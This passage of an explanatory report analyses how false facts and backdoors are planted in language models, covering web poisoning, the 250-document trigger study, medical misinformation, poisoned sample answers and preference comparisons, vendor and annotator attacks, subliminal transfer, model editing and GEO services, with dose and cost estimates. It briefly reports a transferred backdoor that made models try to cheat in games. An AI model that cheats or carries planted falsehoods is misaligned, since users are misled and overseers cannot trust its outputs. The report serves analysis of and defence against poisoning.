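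The activists behind Poison Fountain want models to be less reliable and hardly care whether the false fact is an invented baseball team or the wrong date for a bridge. There appear to be few of them. Of the 3,312 anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues at CISPA identified on Reddit, 151, or 4.6%, involved poisoning data by means other than altered images. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the service's own forum.

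Many site owners only want the crawlers to leave. A tarpit succeeds if a crawler gives up or wastes effort, and any nonsense that reaches a dataset is a by-product. Far more owners block crawlers than try to trap them. The CISPA study cites a count of more than one million Cloudflare customers who had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. It also cites earlier research in which over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in the C4 dataset became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Like opting out of AI search features, blocking can remove accurate pages that would have contradicted a falsehood.

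A site owner that publishes its own dataset can also alter the data before releasing it. Volunteers who republish Stack Exchange's question-and-answer archive claim in Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) that the company has added "watermarking/data poisoning" to its releases since June 2025, though apparently not to the December one. The volunteers are only one side of a dispute over access to the archive, and a watermark might serve mainly to trace who has copied the data. If the claim is right, however, the alterations reached users through the official download, without having to get past a crawler.

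Opportunists may not be thinking about models. The new owner of the expired domain was selling advertising space, and firms that paid for press releases on Glassbridge's sites presumably wanted customers. DFRLab nevertheless got Llama to reproduce phone numbers and addresses from some of those press releases. Fraudsters who plant false support numbers for search engines to find could get them into a model's weights in the same way, with no extra effort.

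## How much planted text changes a trained model?

A web page that passes a developer's filters is still a tiny part of the training set. Researchers have measured how much planted text it takes to change a model, either as a share of the training text or as a number of documents. Planting 0.1% of the 11 trillion tokens in NIST's example would mean writing 11 billion tokens, or about 22 million documents of 500 tokens each. But if a few hundred documents were enough regardless of the dataset's size, one person with a language model could produce them in an afternoon.

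### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest received 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran each combination three times and also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models, which made 72 models in total.

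Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ)]

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to each token given those before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

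With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed in all of them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack on the largest model was no weaker.

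In an experiment that used less compute, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

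### Why 250 pages may not change a fact

Clean training text had nothing that contradicted the trigger in this experiment, so adding another 200 billion clean tokens didn't counteract the planted documents. Another 200 billion tokens of web text would, however, contradict a planted falsehood about the capital of France, because they would include many more statements that it is Paris. The figure of 250 documents therefore isn't evidence that 250 web pages can make a chatbot repeat any falsehood.

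Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a model that hadn't yet had chatbot training. The company says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

Anthropic also argues that attackers have mainly struggled to get any text into a training set, and that the exact number of documents was a smaller obstacle. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment planted on a page with a comment section has about a 4% chance of entering an open training set. At that rate, getting 250 comments in would take about 6,300 attempts:

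250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

Website moderators would have to leave all of these comments up until the crawler arrived.

### What a false claim has to outweigh

During training, a model improves its score by giving more probability to the words that actually come next. Suppose the training text contains *T* sentences saying that Tarrowby Bridge opened in 1934 and *F* otherwise identical sentences saying 1927. If the model gives 1927 a probability of *p* and 1934 a probability of 1 − *p*, its average error on these sentences is

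L(p) = −[F log p + T log(1 − p)] ÷ (F + T)

The error is smallest when

p = F ÷ (F + T)

An ideal learner that couldn't tell reliable sources from unreliable ones would therefore give each year a probability equal to its share of the sentences, so it would favour 1927 once *F* exceeded *T*. The counts below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Fact (invented counts) | True statements | False statements needed for p = 50% | p after 250 false statements |
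|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrowby Bridge opened in 1934 | 6 | 6 | 98% |
| The capital of France is Paris | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

If the dataset grew tenfold, it might contain ten million statements about Paris, and an attacker would need ten times as many false ones. It might still contain only six true statements about the bridge, because collecting more of the web doesn't increase how much people have written about it. On this reasoning, an attacker needs a roughly constant share of the data to change a famous fact but may need only a constant number of documents to change an obscure one.

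Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the same ratio in *Layer of Truth*. They continued training existing models on true and false versions of chosen statements, with false shares such as 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%. Their training text consisted entirely of these statements, so a 10% false share there is a much stronger dose than false claims on 10% of the pages about a subject in an ordinary web crawl.

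The formula also assumes that the model learns every sentence it reads. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that most knowledge appears only rarely in web text, and that training loses or distorts some of it. This fits the idea that obscure facts are poorly defended. But a model that failed to learn 1934 from six sentences will probably not learn 1927 from seven. A false claim has to appear often enough for the model to learn it, as well as often enough to outweigh the truth.

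For the bridge, learning the false year may be the harder part. The models that Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned usually needed thousands of documents to begin favouring a false claim, but those claims were detailed stories, and a single year might take fewer. Sutradhar and Roger trained a small model on 40 false facts. Its belief rate rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500. They were mainly interested in getting models to accept new facts from a prompt, so these rates don't show how many documents an attacker would need to plant a particular falsehood.

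### Making Berlin the capital of France

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, dislodged famous facts with 1,000 statements per country, although the simple formula suggests this should be almost impossible. They continued training eight existing models, the largest with 48 billion weights, on text that included statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same text with the true capitals.

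The researchers checked which of the two capitals each model assigned a higher probability. After 500 false statements per country, two small models still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000, both ranked the false one higher every time, and the average for each of the eight models was between 95.8% and 100%. This test doesn't show how often a model would write the false capital, because it compares only two answers.

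The true capitals had almost certainly appeared more than 1,000 times in these models' original training text, so the result can't depend only on the number of true and false statements. The false statements came last and close together, which probably gave them more influence than they would have had if scattered through the original text. A developer's employee could arrange that, but a stranger publishing web pages can't control the order in which a model is trained on them.

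The effect was also much smaller when the models had to use the fact. Tian and Rizoiu designed a game in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then uses the answers to pick one of eight city cards. The poisoned models almost always favoured the false capital when asked directly, but the game ended on the false capital's card only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time. Some models also made many other mistakes. Gemma 2, with nine billion weights, picked the right card in 61.7% of games after training with false capitals, compared with 88.1% after the same training with true ones.

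### A medical test at 0.001%

A false medical claim competes with more published text than a false date for a bridge does, because doctors and health authorities write so much. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* a simulated attack on the Pile, a widely used training dataset. NYU Langone, the health system where some of the researchers work, says that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful output. One of their invented examples was a study claiming that surgeons could safely open a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

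The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% when the researchers used prompts designed to provoke them, and it describes the attack as cheap and technically simple. That increase could matter a great deal in medicine, but it's far from making the falsehood the model's usual answer. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* went further, reporting that "the entire training set becomes likely to propagate errors".

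A 0.001% dose also grows with the dataset, from one million tokens out of 100 billion to 110 million out of 11 trillion. The result doesn't show which amount an attacker would need for a larger model, because that depends on whether the share or the number of planted documents matters for medical claims.

The poisoned medical models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so those tests did not reveal the damage. Tian and Rizoiu found something similar when they gave 14,042 general-knowledge questions to a model they had trained on false capitals. It scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 points below a model trained on the true capitals, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Most of the loss therefore came from the extra training itself.

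Alber and colleagues also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a structured database of medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful output, and 81.3% of the statements it flagged were harmful. Such a checker can work only where someone has already recorded the right answers, as medical researchers have for many drugs and diseases. TechSpot points out that misinformation already on the web could affect models in the same way without anyone planning an attack.

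### Does chatbot training remove the falsehood?

The training that turns a model into a chatbot could overwrite something planted earlier. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, using models of 604 million to 7 billion weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave it chatbot training.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After chatbot training |
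|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Remained, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Remained |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent sign of reduced safety |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false comparison | No | Remained |

The last row is the closest to a false date. The researchers planted 50 product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson printers, and 50 false comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. They tested the models with questions that weren't in the training text and counted a success when the false answer was more probable than the true one. The models still leaned towards the planted answers after chatbot training.

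Ordinary chatbot training may simply have contained little that opposed the planted text. It used general conversations and examples of safe behaviour, which probably included little about the height of Mont Blanc. The safety examples did directly oppose the habit of complying with harmful requests, the one behaviour that did not measurably survive.

For these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues planted 100 million tokens, which was 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens and about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. If they divided the tokens evenly, each comparison received about a million. They had written only 40 training questions per comparison, so the same short dialogues must have appeared many times, and a developer who removes duplicates would probably have discarded most of them. They also showed that an attack could survive at 0.001%, but they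 tested that share only for an attack that makes the model produce gibberish.

They considered 0.1% achievable because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset behind their models, and Carlini and colleagues had put the share of Wikipedia that vandals could alter at 6.5%. Multiplying the two gives just under 0.3%. With Wikipedia's much smaller share of Dolma 3, the same calculation gives

0.065 × 0.067% ≈ 0.004%

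The comparison is rough, because one figure is measured in documents and the other in amount of text, and a developer may train on Wikipedia several times. But it suggests that Wikipedia alone would no longer be enough to reach 0.1%.

### Later training and corrections

The effect of further training on a falsehood a model has already learned depends on the subject of the new text. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned Qwen models for 2,048 more steps on text that didn't mention the affected countries, and the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. When they trained on the correct statements instead, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons.

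Both results fit the idea of competition, since sentences naming Paris give the model an answer to replace Berlin and unrelated text does not. The German-language backdoor did weaken during clean training, but that clean text competed with it by giving the model a great deal of practice at continuing English text in English.

Correcting the answer didn't always repair the model. In one experiment, the original poisoning replaced true statements with false ones. After correction, the models named the right capitals but chose the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after identical training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, corrected models scored 82.7%. Planted web pages are more like this second case because they seldom remove the true accounts. The correction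 experiments used one type of model and three runs, so the size of the damage elsewhere is uncertain.

### When the number fades and the story stays

A planted claim often contains a number and a story, and a model can learn them separately. Tian and Rizoiu studied this with real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit deliberately.

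The researchers trained a model on 100 passages of this material, which made up 1.76% of a small training set, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a tester who searched for that number would have missed the other eight false accounts.

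They then wrote new passages to test the count and the wording separately. When the passages gave the true count of 24 but said "arrests for arson", 58.3% of answers still falsely claimed arrests. When the passages described the charges correctly but gave the false count of 183, no answers claimed arson arrests, though 41.7% repeated the false count.

As training on the Facebook posts continued, replies giving the false number, 183, fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48 between two checkpoints. But when the researchers compared the reported counts with thresholds of 50 and 100, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Not all of these errors came from the posts, because models trained on unrelated text got 68 of 96 wrong. If someone planted a story that Tarrowby Bridge opened before the 1929 stock market crash, a model might stop giving 1927 as the opening year but still describe the bridge as older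 than it is.

### Do larger datasets make this easier?

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger training datasets give an attacker more places to plant text while the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly the same. They also cite earlier evidence that larger models can learn from fewer examples. When they planted backdoors during fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed again stayed nearly the same, even after they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

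*PoisonForge* (2026), a test of attacks during fine-tuning, likewise found that the design of the poison mattered more than model size. Its most effective attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in 11 of 12 open-weight models. But poisoned examples made up 1% of the training data, and the experiments hardly varied that share, so the results don't show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would have been enough.

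Several things make it harder for a planted falsehood to last. Larger datasets contain more true statements about famous subjects. Filters reject some planted pages, and removing duplicates can reduce 250 copies of a paragraph to one, although an attacker can easily use a language model to write 250 different versions to avoid this. If someone notices the error, the developer can add correct examples later.

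The argument that attacks get easier is therefore more convincing for Tarrowby Bridge than for the capital of France. A crawl ten times the size might include no new account of the bridge but many more websites where an attacker could publish a false one. We still can't tell from the experiments above how many pages the attack would take, because none of them involved training a model from scratch while separately varying the numbers of true and false statements about an obscure fact.

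As with a weight edit, a false year learned in training probably matters most when the chatbot doesn't search the web or when its search finds nothing about the bridge.

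## What can data vendors, annotators and synthetic-data suppliers change?

Training material from a paid supplier goes straight to the developer, while a stranger's blog comment has to get past a crawler and several filters. The developer has paid for the material and has little reason to throw it away, so the first two factors in the chain of probabilities are close to 1. A false claim's success then depends on whether the buyer spots it and whether the model learns it.

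### What developers buy

Publishers and forums license their archives to developers. Specialist firms hire people to write sample answers and grade a model's attempts, and other suppliers use one language model to generate training text for another. Developers can also combine existing datasets, as *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes.

Mercor, one of the best-known specialist firms, was founded in 2023 and recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from model developers, and the firm pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. Recruiters now offer lawyers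 $400 an hour for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Developers publish little about how they inspect what they buy, so the last column below lists checks that they could make.

| Supplier | What it controls | What the buyer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of an archive | The text in the delivered copy | Whether the copy matches the public pages or an older crawl |
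| Firm that hires experts | The answers, the grades and the choice of people | Whether other graders agree, and how the experts do on questions with known answers |
| Supplier of generated text | The model, its instructions and the selection of outputs | Whether the text contains false claims, and which model wrote it |

To try to make a chatbot say, wrongly, that Tarrowby Bridge opened in 1927, an archive's owner could change a digit in the parish history, or an expert could write that year in a sample answer. Either could also make the same error by accident, and the buyer would find it hard to tell whether it was deliberate.

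### Why a few examples can count for more

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that the sets of sample answers developers use after the main training are small compared with the original training text. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues used 24,500 sample answers in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). A hundred false ones would make up 0.4% of that set, whereas a hundred documents of 500 tokens each would make up less than a millionth of 1% of an 11-trillion-token training set.

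Developers may also train on a small set several times, so the model sees each false example more than once. The examples are already written as a user's question and a chatbot's reply, and the model trains on them late, when less training remains to overwrite them. A set of a few thousand answers is unlikely to include another answer that gives the right year for the bridge.

### Poisoned sample answers

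Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tried to make models classify any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They used ten training sets of about 500 examples each and spread 100 poisoned examples evenly over five of them. The poisoned examples had false labels, such as an insult to Bond marked as praise. After ten passes through all ten sets, a model with three billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned Bond in 13 tasks that weren't part of the training.

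The attack also worked when every label was correct, so checking each label would not have exposed it. The researchers picked barely positive texts that mentioned Bond repeatedly. A hundred of these texts produced a misjudgement rate of 55.6%, and 400 raised it to 77.6%.

Wan and colleagues also tried removing the examples that a partly trained model predicted worst. Discarding 6.3% of the training set removed half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the model misclassified 35.2% of the Bond texts, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 3%. The experiment tested an attitude tied to a trigger phrase, so it's only indirect evidence about planting a date.

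### Poisoned comparisons

Annotators often compare two answers and say which is better. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives an answer *A* a score *r(A)* and predicts that people will prefer it to *B* with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model scores the answer giving 1927 two points higher than the one giving 1934, it predicts that people will choose the 1927 answer 88% of the time.

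In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used poisoned comparisons to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a flattering or unflattering way. They added 3,500 false comparisons to a public dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to another of 44,000 (4.6%). The larger dataset came from Reddit, where members' votes had decided which reply counted as better, so even a forum's archive can contain strangers' judgements. The researchers also added the poisoned replies to the sample answers.

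The model then wrote 32 answers to each question, and the reward model picked the best one for further training. This selection can greatly amplify a rare answer. If a share *s* of the answers contain a claim and the reward model always prefers it, the claim appears in the selected answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)³²

A claim in 5% of the answers would then appear in 81% of those selected.

After three rounds, the attack worked in 18 of 24 combinations of name, attitude and dataset. The researchers counted a success if the model mentioned the name with the intended attitude in at least 10% of its top answers and did so increasingly often. In 10 of the 12 flattering cases, the model did so in at least 95% of its top answers. Unflattering mentions were harder to produce. A chatbot that praises Coca Cola in almost every reply would be easy to notice, whereas a wrong year would appear only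 when someone asked about the bridge.

A clean reward model seldom picked the poisoned model's answers that contained the planted name unless most of the answers contained it. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest getting sample answers and comparisons from different sources. A vendor that sells both has more influence than one that sells only one of them.

### Facts, and attacks at two stages

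*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) later tested false facts more directly. The researchers first gave themselves a vendor's access, so they could write both the question and the answer. They made 200 of 2,000 training examples assert false claims about invented creatures, such as an animal called a wag, and marked those answers as good. After training, a model with seven billion weights chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general-knowledge test barely changed.

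An ordinary user, who can only prompt the model and rate its answers, did much worse. The model chose the false claim up to 65% of the time in the multiple-choice test, but went back to its old answers when writing freely. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its open-ended answers were false. Much of a vendor's advantage therefore comes from being able to write the answers used in training.

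The model's earlier training included nothing about wags, a gap known as a data void, so the same attack might do worse against a well-known fact. Hillel and colleagues also tested whether an attacker with a user's access could plant false financial news. Adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 honest ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. As in the 250-document experiment, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share. But they measured this with multiple-choice questions, which were easier to influence.

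Other results are less favourable to an attacker. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured answers that were negative about AI. Two models learned to prefer the poisoned answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of those training pairs, but the effect on new questions was limited. Studies cited in *SAFER* (2025) planted backdoors with 0.5% poisoned comparisons or manipulated a model by flipping 0.3% of the labels. A theoretical analysis cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) found that an attacker might need to add a large set of comparisons. These studies had different goals, so none of their percentages is a reliable estimate of how much data an attacker would have to poison to make a model assert a false date.

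Sanderson and colleagues trained models first on sample answers and then on comparisons, and planted a backdoor, a trigger phrase that made the models comply with harmful requests. Clean comparisons reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. But it succeeded nearly every time in a model with 1.7 billion weights when they poisoned both 0.5% of the 4,500 sample refusals (about 22 examples) and up to 1% of the comparisons.

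A developer that tests each supplier's data separately could therefore conclude that both datasets are harmless. Buying from two firms also gives less protection if the same person can get work at both. But the clean comparisons in this experiment directly opposed the planted behaviour, and comparisons that never mention Tarrowby Bridge might leave a false year in place.

### Text written by another model

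If a supplier's model has wrongly learned that the bridge opened in 1927, the text it generates may state that year, and the buyer's model can learn it. The supplier may not know about the mistake. An annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answer can pass on its errors in the same way, and the buyer then pays an expert's rate for synthetic text. The buyer can at least search the text for explicit claims.

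Training data can pass on some traits without mentioning them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student acquired the same preference. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), both models had to start from the same trained model, called the base model.

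A simplified calculation shows why sharing a base helps. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let *J* describe how the outputs respond to small changes in weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Because this can't be negative, a small training step never moves the student against the teacher's change, Δ, whatever the training text is about. If the student started from different weights, Δ would not have the same meaning for it.

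Later experiments found that a shared base makes a large difference but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on number lists. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
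|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between different models. Qwen students trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers chose cats, dogs and tigers less often than before. But number lists may be unusually bad at transferring preferences, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which ordinary prose transferred them between model families.

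Traits other than favourite animals can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students got better at counting letters and picked up a backdoor that made them try to cheat in 58.3% of game episodes, although the transfer data for the backdoor contained only numbers. Students also learned to predict the outputs of a randomly generated network. Of these results, this is the closest to learning an arbitrary fact, because nobody could guess the outputs from general knowledge.

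These experiments transferred preferences, skills and a backdoor, but they don't show whether a single date would transfer the same way. A supplier that wanted to plant 1927 would probably do better to state it explicitly in the text. Subliminal learning matters more for a buyer that screens data by searching the text. Scrambling the data may not help either. In some Pythia models, 40–92% of the transfer survived when Tang and colleagues kept only how often each number appeared. A simpler precaution is to start from a different base model than the supplier used.

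### Stolen data and altered data

In the best-documented vendor incident of 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed on March 30 to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. The data allegedly included source code, candidates' profiles and video interviews, and was for sale for about $1 million. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor told TechCrunch the breach was linked to the open-source project LiteLLM.

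Meta paused its work with Mercor and hadn't resumed it by July. Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They alleged that the breach exposed facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims.

Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's head denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

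Theft and resale can reveal a developer's methods or help a competitor, but they don't change the output of the developer's model. To change it, an intruder would also need write access to the files, and the buyer would have to train on the altered version. None of these accounts describes this or identifies a vendor that deliberately planted a false fact. Hershkovitz lists annotation as a plausible route for poisoning, but none of the memorandum's four main cases involves a data vendor. The nearest example is the volunteers' unconfirmed claim that Stack Exchange altered its own data releases.

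This is limited reassurance, because vendors and developers keep their contracts and datasets private.

### A bribed annotator and a dishonest firm

A bribed annotator can usually change only the items that the firm assigns, and may never see a question about Tarrowby Bridge. Futurism reports that Mercor's workers don't know whose model they are training, so somebody who wanted to change a particular chatbot wouldn't know whom to bribe. An infiltrator who gets hired doesn't need to pay a bribe and earns wages from the firm.

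Overlapping graders also limit what one person can do. Suppose three people judge each answer and the majority decides. If one of them always votes for 1927 and each honest grader independently makes a mistake with probability *e*, the majority is wrong with probability

1 − (1 − e)²

| Who is dishonest (invented error rates) | Honest graders wrong 5% of the time | Honest graders guessing |
|---|---|---|
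| Nobody | 0.7% | 50% |
| One grader in three | 10% | 75% |
| The firm, which controls all three votes | 100% | 100% |

Graders are good at catching a wrong answer about the capital of France because they know the right one, but they will catch a wrong answer about the bridge only if they look up the county survey. A dishonest grader is also somewhat hard to detect because honest annotators disagree with each other. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, which assumes a grader who deliberately reverses some of the choices.

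A dishonest firm can choose the graders, rewrite the answers after they have finished and prepare the records that an auditor sees. The buyer then needs a check that the firm doesn't control, such as sending a random sample to another supplier. If the buyer rechecks 1% of the items and the firm has falsified 100 of them, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the second supplier recognises only half of the errors, the chance of catching one falls to 39%.

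The firm also has more to lose. A contract can let the buyer inspect the work or claim damages. Mercor earns about nine-tenths of its revenue from a small group of customers, who would probably leave if they found deliberate falsehoods. Meta stopped working with Mercor over a theft. An established vendor is therefore unlikely to risk its business to falsify one date. These incentives are weaker for a new firm with no reputation, or for one whose owner or government cares more about spreading the claim than about keeping the contract.

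## How do the routes compare in access, cost and reach?

A data vendor is far more likely than a blogger to get a false date into a model's training data, but the vendor risks losing its biggest customers, while the blogger risks very little. To compare all the routes this way, we need a few prices and times.

### What an attempt costs

A small website probably costs less than $100 a year (an estimate), and commenting on someone else's site is free. The website's cost covers hosting and a domain name. For .com names, registrars add a margin to the wholesale fee charged by Verisign, which runs the registry. Verisign (2026) announced that this fee would rise from $10.26 to $10.97 a year on November 1.

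GEO firms charge much more. Caixin Global (2026) reports that listed Chinese companies pay about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,300) a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan (roughly $2,900 to $4,400) a month, to influence chatbots' answers to investors' questions about company earnings. WebFX, an American agency that sells such services, gives a price range of $1,500 to more than $50,000 a month.

The sellers in Caixin's report guarantee that 80–90% of investors who ask about a company's earnings will see the tailored version. Another provider claimed it could get a product into the top three on virtually any AI platform, according to CGTN (2026). Neither claim is an independent measurement. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports at least one success. A boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month package, and during that time it appeared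 at the top when users asked various assistants to recommend a brand.

China Central Television tested the method in March 2026 by having someone from the trade promote an invented fitness wristband, the Apollo-9. He generated more than ten fake articles with software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband, and three days later several platforms were recommending it without prompting, according to China Media Project (2026). The wristband was fictional, like the subject of Germain's hot-dog page, but it competed with real wristbands for recommendations.

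Editing a model costs even less than a web page. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), an edit with ROME, the method that rewrites one matrix, took 7.6 seconds on average. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) lists a time of 210.77, presumably in seconds, for ten ROME edits to a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. That is about 21 seconds per edit. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, puts the median rent for a group of chips that includes Nvidia's A100 and H100 at $1.60 an hour, so one edit costs about

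21 ÷ 3,600 × $1.60 ≈ $0.01

Some methods also need preparation. In *LOKI* (2026), AlphaEdit took 20.2 seconds per edit, or roughly 35 seconds with its preparation spread over 600 edits. The preparation therefore took about two and a half hours in total, or $4 at the same rent. These are estimates, and the editor's own time would probably cost more than the computing.

### How long training takes to have an effect

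Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026 as the end of the model's training data and September 1 as its release date, a gap of two to three months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists January 2026 and June 9 for the previous model, a gap of four to five months.

If Anthropic had collected a page in early February, just after the January cutoff, the first Fable model to include it would have been the September release, about seven months later. The delay for these two models therefore ranges from about two to seven months, depending on when the page appears. Other developers' delays may be shorter or longer.

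One crawl could also affect several models. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same January cutoff for Fable 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, although a shared cutoff doesn't prove that Anthropic trained all three on the same pages.

### The comparison

In the table, "est." marks an estimate. The last column distinguishes between what people have done in practice, what researchers have shown in tests, and what is only argued.

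| Actor | Access needed | Money | Skill | Delay before effect | How long it lasts | Users it could reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher or commenter | A website or forum account | $0–100 a year (est.), or thousands of dollars a month for GEO | Low | Hours to days | Until the page disappears from search and stored copies | Anyone whose question retrieves the page | Observed in use: false support numbers |
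| Search operator | Control of the index and ranking | Little extra (est.), but a web index is costly to build | High | Hours to days (est.) | Until the operator changes the ranking again | Over 2.5 billion a month for Google's AI Overviews | Observed in use for removing spam; only argued for steering a fact |
| Owner of a private index | Control of the firm's files | Almost nothing (est.) | Low | Minutes to a day (est.) | Until someone corrects the files | People who can use the firm's chatbot | Shown in tests on fixed collections |
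| Hub uploader | A hub account and an open-weight model | One cent to a few dollars per edit (est.) | Moderate | Minutes to upload; no limit on the wait for a user | As long as someone runs the file, unless later training removes the edit | Users of services that run the file | Shown in a test |
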